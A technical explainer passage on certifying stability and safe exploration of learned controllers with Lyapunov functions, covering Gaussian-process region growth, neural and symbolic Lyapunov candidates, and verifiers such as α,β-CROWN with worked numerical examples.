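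## Can a system enlarge its safe region by learning without leaving it?

A certified region is often small because the designer knows little about the machine. Measurements could enlarge the region, but the most useful ones would have to be taken outside it, where nobody has proved that the machine can recover. The designer needs this data to prove that a state is safe, but can't send the machine there to collect it until the proof exists.

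The way out is to draw conclusions about states outside the region from measurements inside it. Take the one-state system that illustrated adaptive control, but replace the term a·x with an unknown function g:

x' = g(x) + u

The actuator can deliver at most 3 in either direction, and the backup controller commands -5·x up to that limit. The designer knows that g(0) = 0 and assumes that g has a Lipschitz constant of 4, meaning that it changes by at most 4 per unit of x. For positive x, g is then at most 4·x, and the backup controller can overcome it as long as 4·x is below 3. This certifies positive states up to 0.75.

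Now suppose the machine measures g at 0.5, well inside the region, and gets 1.0 with an error of at most 0.05. Beyond that point,

g(x) ≤ 1.05 + 4·(x - 0.5)

which stays below 3 up to about 0.99. One safe measurement has extended this side of the region by almost a third. The machine may now go to 0.9 and measure again.

### The algorithm of Berkenkamp and colleagues

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) turned this idea into an algorithm for machines with several state variables. Earlier work had enlarged the safe region for a fixed controller, but their algorithm also improves the controller, which can be a neural network. They start with a rough model of the machine and learn the model's errors with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a function's value at any point. It also gives a standard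 deviation σ for each prediction, which is typically small near measurements and larger far from them.

The algorithm also needs a Lyapunov function V and a first controller that is safe in some small region. It then repeats five steps:

1. Adjust the controller to perform better on the current model, with a penalty wherever V might not fall.
2. Calculate the highest value that V could have after one time step from each state. This is V at the predicted next state plus L_V·β·σ, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V and β is a safety factor.
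3. Test each point x of a grid. The highest possible next value must be below V(x) - L·τ, where τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and L limits how much the one-step change in V can differ between neighbouring states.
4. Find the largest level c at which every grid point with V ≤ c passes. This sublevel set is the new certified region.
5. Consider all pairs of a state in the region and a command after which the machine would provably still be in the region. Take a measurement at the pair where the next value of V is most uncertain, using the controller from step 1 as the backup, and update the Gaussian process.

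If step 1 makes the region smaller, the algorithm can return to the previous controller. The margin L·τ in step 3 covers the states between grid points, which the algorithm does not test.

This margin can require a very fine grid. Berkenkamp and colleagues calculate L from the separate Lipschitz constants of V, the model and the controller. For the cart's certified region with steps of 10 ms, their formula gives an L of about 4.9. At the slowest point on the edge, V falls by only about 0.0015 per step, so a uniform grid would need a spacing of about 0.0003, or roughly 13 million points for two state variables. The formula overestimates L because it adds the limits on how fast V now and V at the next step can change across the region, although the two values change almost in parallel. Calculated directly, L is about 0.017, and a spacing of 0.08 would be enough at the edge.

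The test fails right next to the target on any grid, because V is almost zero there and cannot fall by a fixed margin. The algorithm assumes that the starting region is safe.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the certified region always lies inside the true region of attraction and no measurement takes the machine out of it. An idealised version of the algorithm also finds, after finitely many measurements, essentially the largest region the given V allows. The practical version lacks this second guarantee because the optimisation problem is too hard to solve exactly.

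They tested the practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum with a motor too weak to recover beyond a certain angle. The rough model underestimated the pendulum's mass and ignored friction, so the first controller pushed too weakly and was safe only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown but was still inside the true safe region, and the neural network balanced the pendulum much better than the first controller had. The pendulum never fell during learning.

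### Fitting V to the region

However much data the algorithm collects, the region remains a sublevel set of the V it was given. If V is quadratic, that set is an ellipse, which may fit the true region badly. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, therefore trained V itself, defining it as the squared length of a neural network's output. They restricted the weights of each layer so that only a zero input gives a zero output. This keeps V zero at the target and positive everywhere else throughout training, so only the decrease condition has to be checked.

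Training enlarges the region in rounds. In each round, the program samples states up to a level α·c, higher than the certified level c, and simulates each one for a fixed number of steps. States that end up inside the certified region count as safe. The program then reshapes V so that its level set includes these states and excludes the others, and a grid test like the one above determines the new certified level.

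On a simulated pendulum with a fixed controller, the safe region covered most of the true region of attraction after 18 rounds. It was larger than both the ellipse from linear theory and the region from a sixth-degree polynomial. The comparison with the polynomial is less informative because the method that produced it could not account for the motor's limit. Richards and colleagues do not guarantee that the region grows every round, and it sometimes shrinks, but each region that passes the test is safe.

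The method does not by itself make exploration safe, because it simulates states outside the certified region, and visiting those states could wreck a real machine. Richards and colleagues suggest running the method on the average prediction of a Gaussian process and using its error bounds only in the safety test. A bad prediction would then produce a badly shaped V, but the test could still reject it.

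### What later work has added

Both studies used a simulated pendulum with two state variables, and much of the later work tries to go beyond such systems. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) combines a learned model with predictive control. Its controller requires each plan to end in a known safe set, as a predictive safety filter does, and also bounds the learned model's error along the whole predicted trajectory.

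*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) still lists the need for a safe starting policy and the caution built into Lipschitz constants and grids as practical bottlenecks. It adds that Gaussian processes are hard to scale and tune for systems with many state variables. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) replace the worst case over all plausible models with a finite set of sampled models, and require the controller to satisfy the constraints on every one. They prove safety during learning with high probability under regularity conditions and report safe exploration on real robots. For larger systems, they use a set of neural networks as the sampled models. This approach is easier to compute, but a controller that is safe on every sample can still fail if the real machine behaves like none of them.

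*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) enlarges the set of states in which its learned model is reliable. In one task, the initial data were far from the goal, and the controller improved gradually as the set grew. In a task with more state variables, the set grew less and performance stagnated. The paper lists expanding the set in high dimensions as a limitation.

Other work changes how the region grows or what the machine has to learn. *Adaptive Data Harvesting for Efficient Neural Network Learning with Universal Constraints* (2026) trains a second policy to choose the factor α in a scheme like Richards and colleagues', and obtains larger certified regions than with a fixed α. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) searches for the most accurate model and the largest safe region together, since each limits the other.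 *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) drops the assumption that the same command always has the same effect, which can fail when, for example, a rover skids on unfamiliar ground. It also learns which states are safe, and bounds only the probability of a violation.

### Assumptions that the data cannot confirm

The one-state system shows what happens if the smoothness assumption is wrong. Suppose g actually rises by 6 per unit beyond 0.5. The measurement at 0.5 is still 1.0, and the calculation still certifies states up to 0.99. But at 0.9 the true value of g is 3.4, more than the actuator can overcome, so the machine runs away when it goes there to take its second measurement. More data from inside the old region would not have revealed the error if g was smooth there.

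For a Gaussian process, the smoothness assumption enters through the safety factor β. In the theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues,

β = B + 4·s·√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where s describes the measurement noise, γ measures how much the data can reveal about the unknown function, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. B is an upper limit on the norm of the model error, a number that is larger for functions that vary more strongly or more abruptly. The designer has to supply B. *PACSBO* (2024) notes that too high a value makes exploration overly cautious and too low a value can make it unsafe.

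In their experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 because the theoretical value was too cautious. They acknowledge that the bound then holds with high probability at each state separately, whereas the theorem requires it to hold with high probability at all states together. If each of 100 independent bounds held with a probability of 95%, the probability that all of them held would be less than 1%. Errors at neighbouring states are not independent, so the real probability would be higher, but nobody has calculated it. The theorem therefore does not cover the run, though the pendulum never fell, which is evidence that the method works on this pendulum.

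In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found the same shortcut throughout a related field, in which an algorithm tunes a controller on a real machine by trying only settings it considers safe. To their knowledge, every implementation of the popular SafeOpt family of algorithms used a rule of thumb for β, which voids the safety guarantee. In a later summary, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report that such rules led to significant violations of the bounds even in fairly benign numerical tests. Valid bounds that are only slightly wider exist, but they still require B, and the researchers know of no way to derive it from what engineers usually know about a machine.

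Their alternative relies only on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise, like the calculation for the one-state system. An engineer can sometimes get a Lipschitz constant from physics or a detailed simulation, so this assumption is easier to judge, though it can also be wrong. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead uses the data to estimate an upper limit on the norm and proves safety for the resulting algorithm. Any such estimate needs assumptions, because a finite number of measurements cannot rule out a narrow spike between two of them.

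The method also needs a safe region to start from. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest designing the first controller with the rough model, since most models are accurate near the target. If the rough model is inaccurate there, the first measurement may take the machine to a state it cannot return from.

### Restricting the learner to actions that lower V

Researchers used Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with a numerical reward or cost) well before these algorithms. *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002) restricts the learner to actions that lower a Lyapunov function by at least a fixed amount. The state then reaches the target set within a known number of steps, even if the learner chooses among these actions at random. This guarantee covers every trajectory, but the designer must already know the system well enough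 to build such actions. Learning also does not enlarge the region.

In Perkins and Barto's main example, a simulated pendulum has to swing up with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The Lyapunov function is the additional energy the pendulum needs to reach the upright position. They compared four sets of actions and stopped any attempt after 900 seconds. All figures are from tests without exploration.

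| Actions available | Success in first 10 tests | Mean time, first 10 tests | Mean time, last 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only actions that add energy | 100% | 25 s | 21.0 s |
| The same, plus constant torque either way | 96% | 71 s | 19.8 s |
| Constant torque only | 82% | 222 s | 19.5 s |
| Constant torque and a balancing controller | 50% | 584 s | 18.7 s |

The last learner also had to reach the upright position without help, whereas in the other three cases the pendulum coasted up once it had enough energy. The restricted learner started out by far the best but ended up the slowest. A faster swing-up sometimes involves pushing against the motion to turn the pendulum round sooner, but the restricted learner was not allowed to do this because it briefly removes energy.

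### Limits on an average cost

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "Lyapunov function" for something that gives a weaker guarantee. Each state x has a cost d(x), for example 1 on an obstacle and 0 elsewhere, and their function L must satisfy

d(x) + (expected L at the next state) ≤ L(x)

at every state until the run ends, with L at the starting state no higher than a budget d0. Adding up these inequalities along a run shows that the expected total cost is at most d0. But L only has to fall on average, so it can rise on any particular run, and no sublevel set holds the state in.

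In their experiments, an agent crosses a grid of 625 squares with obstacles, and d0 is usually 5. A policy that hits no obstacles in nine runs out of ten and 50 in the tenth meets this limit because it averages five hits per run. Chow and colleagues also describe a version that counts only the first entry into a hazardous region, so the expected cost equals the probability of ever entering it. With a budget of 0.01, one run in a hundred may still enter the region, and only a budget of zero would rule this out.

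If the model is known and the calculations are exact, each new policy stays within the budget as long as the previous one did. With neural networks, estimates replace the exact values. In those experiments, training began with a random policy, and once the algorithm had found a policy within the budget, later policies stayed within it.

*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) extends the approach to continuous commands such as motor torques and keeps the limit on expected cost. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) resembles the Simplex architecture in falling back on a policy already known to be safe, but its test also uses an expected cost instead of V. Limiting expected cost is reasonable for harm that builds up over many visits to a bad state, like wear on a machine, but it is poorly suited to preventing collisions, because even one is unacceptable.

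## How is a Lyapunov function found for a learned controller?

Most of the certificates described so far start from a known V. The cart's V came from a matrix equation, which works because the closed loop under the backup controller is linear. A neural network controller usually makes the closed loop nonlinear, and there is no general method for finding V in that case.

The difficulty is rarely that V does not exist. In the middle of the twentieth century, mathematicians proved a series of converse theorems, which say that very broad classes of stable systems do have a Lyapunov function. If the system settles fast enough, one can be built by adding up the squared distance from the target along the whole future path:

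V(x) = ∫ |x(t)|² dt, from 0 to infinity, for the path that starts at x

As the system moves, less of the path lies ahead, so V falls. For the cart under its backup controller, this integral is exactly the V from the matrix equation. For a nonlinear system, evaluating the integral requires computing the path from every state, which a Lyapunov function is meant to avoid. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, conclude that converse theorems give little practical help in finding V except for the simplest systems. They also prove that deciding stability is NP-hard for systems with cubic equations, so no method is likely to be fast on all of them.

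### Matrix equations and sums of squares

The matrix equation is still useful close to the target, where an engineer can replace the closed loop with its linear approximation and solve for P. The engineer then lowers the level until V' is negative throughout the sublevel set under the full nonlinear model. The resulting ellipse is often small.

If the equations are polynomials, a computer can search for a V of higher degree. Both V and -V' must then be positive away from the target, but even checking that a given polynomial of degree four is never negative is NP-hard. Sum-of-squares programming therefore imposes a stricter condition that is easier to check: V and -V' must each be a sum of squares of polynomials. The cart's V meets it, since

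V = x1² + ½·(x1 + x2)²
-V' = x1² + x2²

A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals m(x)ᵀQm(x), where m(x) is a list of products of the state variables and Q is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The coefficients of the candidate Lyapunov function V enter the sum-of-squares conditions linearly, so finding V is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers solve well when there are few state variables.

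The stricter condition can exclude valid Lyapunov functions. Ahmadi and Parrilo give a system that has a polynomial Lyapunov function of a certain degree, but a sum-of-squares search at that degree doesn't find one. Raising the degree often helps. A more basic obstacle for learned controllers is that the usual activation functions of neural networks are not polynomials.

### A stable system with no polynomial V

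Even when the equations are simple polynomials, V may have to be something else. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo published this example in 2011:

x1' = -x1 + x1·x2
x2' = -x2

Every path converges to zero, because x2 decays and x1 shrinks once x2 is below 1. Until then x1 grows. From x1 = 10 and x2 = 20, it passes 65 million within 2.3 seconds.

*On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (Ahmadi and El Khadir, 2018) uses this growth to prove that the system has no global polynomial Lyapunov function. Suppose the system starts at x1 = k and x2 = 2k. After a time of ln k, it is at x1 = e^(2(k-1)) and x2 = 2, and V must be lower there than at the start. If V is a polynomial, its starting value grows at most like a power of k. Its later value grows exponentially in k, because a global Lyapunov function has to increase without bound far from the target. For large k the later value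 is therefore higher, which contradicts the requirement that V decrease. The same argument rules out ratios of polynomials. A logarithm avoids the problem by turning exponential growth into linear growth, and V = ln(1 + x1²) + x2² proves stability everywhere.

A safety certificate needs only a bounded region, and there a polynomial is enough. With V = x1² + x2²,

V' = -2·x1²·(1 - x2) - 2·x2²

which is negative away from the target up to a distance of about 2.59. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) likewise notes that the system has a local quadratic Lyapunov function.

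Some systems lack even that. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, give a cubic system with two state variables that has no polynomial Lyapunov function on any neighbourhood of the target, however small. In terms of the distance r and the angle θ, it is

r' = r³·(5·cos 2θ - 1)
θ' = r²

The state circles the target, moving away from it in some directions and towards it in others, but ends each turn closer. The function V = r²·e^(-5·sin 2θ) compensates for these swings, so it falls steadily. Its level sets extend about 148 times as far in one direction as at right angles to it. Liu and Fitzsimmons found the system with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and checked the proof by computer. The system is a counterexample to Ahmadi and Parrilo's conjecture that stable systems whose terms all have the same degree always have a polynomial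 V. Ahmadi and El Khadir had proved that such systems always have a V that is a ratio of polynomials.

### Zubov's equation

These searches look for any V that works, and its sublevel sets may cover only a small part of the region of attraction. An equation due to the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov describes a function W that fills the region exactly:

∇W(x) · f(x) = -φ(x)·(1 - W(x))

The designer chooses the function φ, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. W is zero at the target and rises to 1 at the edge of the region of attraction.

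For the earlier example x' = -x + x³, let φ = 2·x². Then W = x² solves the equation, because 2x·(-x + x³) = -2x²·(1 - x²). W reaches 1 at x = ±1, the true limits of the region. Integrating φ along the future path gives -ln(1 - W), so W is the converse theorem's construction mapped to the range from 0 to 1.

Zubov's equation can be solved by hand for only a few systems, so newer methods train a network to approximate its solution, W. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) reports that this has given less conservative certified regions. The approximation need not satisfy the equation exactly, as long as it passes the ordinary decrease test.

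### Training a network to be V

When a network represents V, training replaces the search for a formula. The loss is a number that measures how badly the current V breaks the Lyapunov conditions. For a discrete-time model, Ledesma Martin and Pauli use

loss at x = β·max(0, ρ·min(|x|, κ) - V(x)) + max(0, V(x_next) - V(x) + δ)

The first term is positive where V is too small, and the second is positive where V does not fall by at least δ. The constants ρ and κ require V to rise away from the target, since a flat V would otherwise nearly satisfy both conditions. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over a sample of states.

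The sample misses some violations, so training runs in a loop:

1. Train the network on the current sample.
2. Search for violations by starting from random states and following the gradient towards a larger violation. Add the states found to the sample.
3. When the search finds nothing more, pass V to a verifier, which examines the whole region.
4. If the verifier returns a state that breaks a condition (a counterexample), add it to the sample and train again. If it proves the conditions, stop.

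The loop may never finish, because the verifier can run out of time and a repair in one place can cause a violation in another.

Without step 3 there is no proof, even if the loss is zero. Suppose a network copies the cart's backup controller everywhere except in a small disc around the state at rest 0.3 metres from the centre, where it outputs zero. A cart at rest there never moves, so V does not fall. If the disc has a radius of 0.005, there is about a 49% chance that 10,000 states drawn at random from the certified region all miss it. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, point out that ordinary training improves average performance, but stability needs a guarantee for the worst state. A targeted search finds more violations than random sampling, but finding none still doesn't prove that none exist.

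### Networks that are positive by construction

Richards and colleagues built their network so that V stays positive throughout training and only the decrease condition needs checking. A simpler design with the same property subtracts a network's value at the target, cuts off negative results and adds a small multiple of the distance:

V(x) = max(0, g(x) - g(0)) + ε·|x|

If g is an input-convex network, whose weights are restricted so that its graph curves only upwards, the sublevel sets are also convex.

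A Polyak-Łojasiewicz network, or PLNet, bounds V from above as well. It has the form V = ½·|G(x) - G(0)|², where G is a network that stretches every distance by a factor between μ and ν. Therefore

½·μ²·|x|² ≤ V(x) ≤ ½·ν²·|x|²

With μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, a sublevel set can reach at most four times as far in one direction as in another.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared these designs in November 2026. They trained a controller and V in three phases, because training both from random weights often fails. In the first phase, the controller learns to imitate a standard linear controller designed for the linear approximation. In the second, V learns to satisfy the conditions for that controller. In the third, both networks train together, and the verifier returns counterexamples until it certifies a square region around the target. A procedure then checks successive rings around the square, without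 retraining, until one fails.

The test systems were an inverted pendulum and a vehicle following a circle of radius 10 metres at 2 metres per second. Each has two state variables. The table gives the average area of the certified region over five runs, before and after the extra rings.

| Candidate for V | Pendulum | With rings | Vehicle | With rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
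| Quadratic function | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| Convex network plus absolute values | 50 | 256 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Convex network plus squares | 34 | 212 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Plain network | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Plain network, made positive | 25 | 112 | 7.4 | 8.6 |

Positivity by construction did not help by itself, since the plain network modified to be positive had the smallest regions in all four columns. The PLNet did best on the pendulum and passed the verifier at the first attempt in every run there, while the plain network needed more than five attempts on average. But the quadratic function beat every network except the PLNet, and with the extra rings it certified more than twice the PLNet's area for the vehicle. In a separate test with one run per setting, the PLNet's regions were largest when ν was only twice μ, which keeps the sublevel sets nearly round. Much of the PLNet's advantage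 may thus come from a simple shape that fits well into a square rather than from a network's flexibility.

The pendulum is also an easy case because its motor can deliver about eight times the torque needed to hold it horizontal. The square covers angles up to 12 radians either way, almost two full turns, so the areas count the same physical positions several times. The verifier skips a small neighbourhood of the target, so the proof doesn't establish that the system converges to the target itself.

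### The gap around the target

Many methods leave such a gap around the target because a verifier cannot reliably tell a tiny negative number from zero. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases*, show that training can produce functions that violate the Lyapunov conditions inside this gap. They tested two earlier methods that left discs with a radius of 0.1 or 0.2 unchecked. Some accepted functions had their lowest point beside the target, others rose inside the disc, and one was not a Lyapunov function at all.

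Lu and colleagues' own candidate adds the squared outputs of a network to a logarithmic term, and it leaves no gap. It succeeded on 90% of 150 variants of a pendulum problem, compared with 12%, 55% and 69% for three earlier methods. An extra loss term that pulls V towards the shape of a round bowl raised this to 99% and made the average region more than seven times larger. However, Lu and colleagues check the decrease condition only on a dense grid, which is not a proof. The method that reached 69% used a much slower solver that checks the whole region, so its success rate is not directly comparable with theirs. Lu and colleagues' formula also does not guarantee that V is positive, because the logarithmic term depends on the sum of the state's deviations and vanishes when they cancel, as 0.1 and -0.1 do.

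Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, close the gap with a calculation. Their composite candidate is

V(x) = |N(x) - N(0)|² + xᵀPx

where N is a network. They choose P after training so that it offsets the network's curvature at the target, and the whole V then behaves there like a solution of the matrix equation. This yields an explicit radius within which V must fall, and a verifier checks the rest. Their loss also rewards the size of the region directly. A grid point counts only if V falls there and at every grid point with a lower V. On two systems with two state variables, the certified regions were larger than those from quadratic functions, and for one of them the region came close to the true region of attraction.

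Hu and colleagues start from data instead of a known model. They assume that the designer can list every term that might appear in the equations, and a missing term would invalidate the whole certificate. They then calculate the coefficients from measurements. With exact measurements, 50 samples were enough for a magnetically levitated ball, and they used 300 for the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos that also has three state variables. If the measurements contain errors of limited size, V has to fall for every model consistent with the data. Near the target they use a second, quadratic Lyapunov function, whose proof needs an upper limit on the curvature of the closed loop. They estimate that limit from sampled states, so the last step again relies on sampling.

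### Formulas proposed by language models

A network with hundreds of weights is hard to interpret and slow to verify, so another line of work looks for V as a short formula. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to read a system's equations and write down V. Training needs many solved examples, which they made by working backwards. They first chose V and then built equations under which it cannot rise, by combining motion down the slope of V with motion along its level sets. For example, V = x1² + x2² can give

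x1' = -2·x1 - x1·x2²
x2' = -2·x2 + x1²·x2

The terms of degree three cancel in V', leaving -4·(x1² + x2²), but this is not obvious from the equations alone.

The model found a Lyapunov function for 10.1% of random polynomial systems with two to five equations, compared with 0.7% for a sum-of-squares tool and 2.1% for the best existing neural tool. Nobody knows how many of these systems are stable, so the model may have solved a large share of the solvable ones. On an easier set that sum-of-squares software can solve, the model scored 84%. Twenty-five master's students, each given half an hour for three problems, scored 9%. The model also rediscovered a non-polynomial V for the system that has no polynomial one.

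A language model that writes a complete formula must choose exact coefficients, which optimisation does better. *SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026) therefore uses a small language model to propose only the terms, such as x1² or x1·e^x1, and calculates the coefficients by convex optimisation. For a model trained on known examples, this raised the number of systems solved from 153 to 297 out of 600. When all proposals fail, a search adds, removes or swaps terms, and the functions it finds become new training data. The full method solved 326 of the 600 systems, compared with 174 for sum-of-squares software and 141 for Alfarano and colleagues' transformer. It also solved 92 of 109 examples from the control literature. For one of these, it found x1² + x1·x2 + x2², where the published function was a polynomial with eight terms. Some of the functions counted as successes passed numerical tests but were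 not proved to be Lyapunov functions.

*A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) describes the transformer approach as a local search. It uses branch and bound instead, which can show that no better formula exists within the chosen family. All these methods need the closed loop written as a reasonably short set of equations. That suits a backup controller, but even Ledesma Martin and Pauli's small controller has 177 weights, which would make the equations very long.

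### Training the controller and V together

If the controller is fixed, there may be no valid V for training to find. Under the rule u = -x1, the cart swings forever, so no V can prove that it settles. Under the weakly damped rule u = -(x1 + 0.2·x2), the cart does settle, but the V from the backup controller still fails because V' = 0.8·x2² at the centre of the track. Training the controller and V together can fix this violation by making the controller brake harder, reshaping V, or both. In Lu and colleagues' pendulum tests, their network for V failed with a linear controller but succeeded in most cases with a controller computed from the slopes of V.

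The same freedom makes training unstable. Each network's target moves whenever the other changes, and no V can certify a bad early controller, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli begin with a working linear controller, while Hu and colleagues first train V to resemble a simple bowl. Units also matter, because the levitated ball moves by only 1.5 millimetres and, without rescaling, one part of the loss can outweigh the other. Requiring a large decrease in V pushes the controller towards violent commands, whereas requiring a small one allows slow convergence and leaves margins too thin for the verifier to confirm.

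Both loss functions reward only stability, so a controller that has learned a harder task, such as driving quickly through a course, could lose some of that skill when it is retrained to make its stability provable. A designer could penalise the controller for deviating from its original commands, but it would then have less freedom to fix violations of the Lyapunov conditions.

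## How is a candidate Lyapunov function checked at every state?

After training, the network V has passed every test on sampled states, but a verifier must still check all the states in between. Most verifiers can only check whether F(x) > 0 for every x in a box, where the box sets a minimum and maximum value for each state variable.

### Putting the question in terms of a box

A certified region is rarely a box, because its shape depends on V. Earlier methods required V to fall in the whole box and then took the largest sublevel set that fitted inside. This asks too much, because V must also fall at states outside the region. For a drone with six state variables, Yang and colleagues could always find violations of this condition. They therefore let the verifier ignore states outside the sublevel set. Every state x in the box B must satisfy

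(V(x_next) ≤ (1 - κ)·V(x) and x_next is in B) or V(x) ≥ ρ

To find the largest level ρ that works, they run the verifier repeatedly, raising ρ after a success and lowering it after a failure.

In continuous time, the state can leave the box where the sublevel set extends past a side. Li and colleagues add the condition that the motion must not point outwards wherever V is below the set's level on a side of the box.

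### SMT solvers, mixed-integer programming and bound propagation

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for a state that violates the condition. If it proves that none exists, the condition holds. The solver dReal can handle sines and exponentials. When it cannot rule out a violation, it reports one that may exist only if the inequality is relaxed by a small tolerance, so some reported violations are false. Yang and colleagues note that SMT-based methods have produced only simple controllers, because formulas that nest the controller, the model and V are hard to solve.

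Mixed-integer programming suits networks built from ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Each neuron gets a binary variable that records whether it is on (z > 0). Once all these variables are fixed, the network is linear. The method is exact for the network, but it also requires the machine's equations to be piecewise linear, which rules out the exact equations of a pendulum.

Bound propagation computes a linear function that lies below F everywhere in the box. If this bound is too loose to prove F > 0, the verifier splits the box and computes the bound again on each part. The calculations run in parallel on graphics processors (GPUs). α,β-CROWN is the leading tool of this kind. Yang and colleagues compared it with a mixed-integer verifier on the same trained networks.

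| System | State variables | Mixed-integer | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8 s | 11 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 13 s | 12 s |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 448 s | 129 s |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 1,935 s | 217 s |

Most of the time for the pendulum is α,β-CROWN's start-up. The paper's own controllers took longer to verify. The one for the six-variable drone took 1.1 hours, and the one for a drone that observes its surroundings only through lidar, with eight variables in the proof, took 8.9 hours.

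### α,β-CROWN on a small function

Take a machine with one state, x' = x² + u, and a controller with a single ReLU neuron:

u = -x - max(0, x - 0.5)

With V = ½·x², V falls at a positive state exactly where x' is negative, which means where

F(x) = x + max(0, x - 0.5) - x² > 0

Suppose we want to prove this for x from 0.1 to 1.2. The verifier replaces each nonlinear operation with a straight line on the safe side of it:

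x² ≤ 1.3·x - 0.12
max(0, x - 0.5) ≥ a·(x - 0.5), for any a from 0 to 1

The first line passes through the curve x² at both ends of the range. Substituting both lines gives a bound on the whole expression:

F(x) ≥ (a - 0.3)·x + 0.12 - 0.5·a

A linear function is lowest at one end of the range, so its minimum is easy to find. The best choice is a = 0.3, which gives F ≥ -0.03. This bound doesn't show that F is positive, although the true minimum of F is 0.09.

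The verifier therefore splits the range at its midpoint, 0.65. In the lower half, the line above x² becomes 0.75·x - 0.065, and a = 0 gives

F(x) ≥ 0.25·x + 0.065 ≥ 0.09

In the upper half the neuron is always on, so its output is exactly x - 0.5. The line above x² is 1.85·x - 0.78, and

F(x) ≥ 0.15·x + 0.28 ≥ 0.37

Both bounds are positive, which completes the proof. Adding the lowest value of each term over the full range would have given -1.34, because that method allows x to take a different value in each term.

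For a large network, α,β-CROWN works backwards from the output to the input, replacing each operation in turn with such lines. According to Li and colleagues, this takes about as long as computing a gradient, and a GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. Before this, the tool searches for a violation by following the gradient, and it stops if it finds one. When it has to split a box, it can choose the variable whose range and slope contribute most to the bound. A box also counts as finished if V is provably at least ρ throughout it. If time runs out, the tool returns "unknown", which is not evidence that V is invalid.

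### The hole around the target

The range in this example starts at 0.1 because F is zero at the target, so no verifier can prove that F is positive there. Allowing F = 0 rarely helps, since the bound would then have to be exact at the target. Splitting the region into smaller boxes doesn't help either, because in a small box around the cart's target, V' and the error of the linear bounds on products such as x1·x2 both shrink with the square of the box's width.

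Verifiers therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. Li and colleagues show that if V provably falls wherever its value lies between c1 and c2, the sublevel sets at both values are invariant, and every path that starts in the larger set enters the smaller one in finite time. With c1 = 0.0025 and c2 = 0.25, the cart comes within 5 centimetres of the centre in at most 7.9 seconds and stays there. It might still circle the centre forever or stop beside it, but the safety guarantee is unaffected because it depends only on the outer set.

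The guarantee is weaker if the unchecked region around the target is a ball instead of a sublevel set of V, since the machine can leave the ball before V starts to fall again. If the check skips the cart's states within 0.1 of the target, the proof shows only that the cart's state stays within about 0.24 of the target.

A verifier can also accept a small tolerance. In an example by Li and colleagues, V at the next step may exceed (1 - κ)·V by up to 0.000001, with κ = 0.1. This has the same effect as a small disturbance in the discrete-time argument, so V is guaranteed to fall only to about 0.00001.

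### Hyperlyve

The linear bounds are loose partly because V and the machine's equations are both nonlinear, and the verifier has to bound them together. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, November 2026) presents a verifier that separates the two. It requires V to be a ReLU network. Each neuron switches on or off at a boundary, and these boundaries divide the box into flat-sided regions. Within each region V is linear, so its slopes are constant.

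The cart has a V of this kind:

V = |x1| + 2·|x1 + x2|

Four ReLU neurons can compute V = |x1| + 2·|x1 + x2|, since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, -z). The lines x1 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 0 divide the states into four regions. Where x1 and x1 + x2 are both positive, V = 3·x1 + 2·x2, and under the backup controller V' = -2·x1 - x2. Within the box |x1| ≤ 0.5 and |x2| ≤ 1, this region has four corners.

| Corner (x1, x2) | V | V' |
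|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | -1 |
| (0.5, 1) | 3.5 | -2 |
| (0.5, -0.5) | 0.5 | -0.5 |

A linear function takes its largest and smallest values over a region at the corners, so these four rows prove that V is positive and falling at every state of the region except the target. The same argument works for the other regions.

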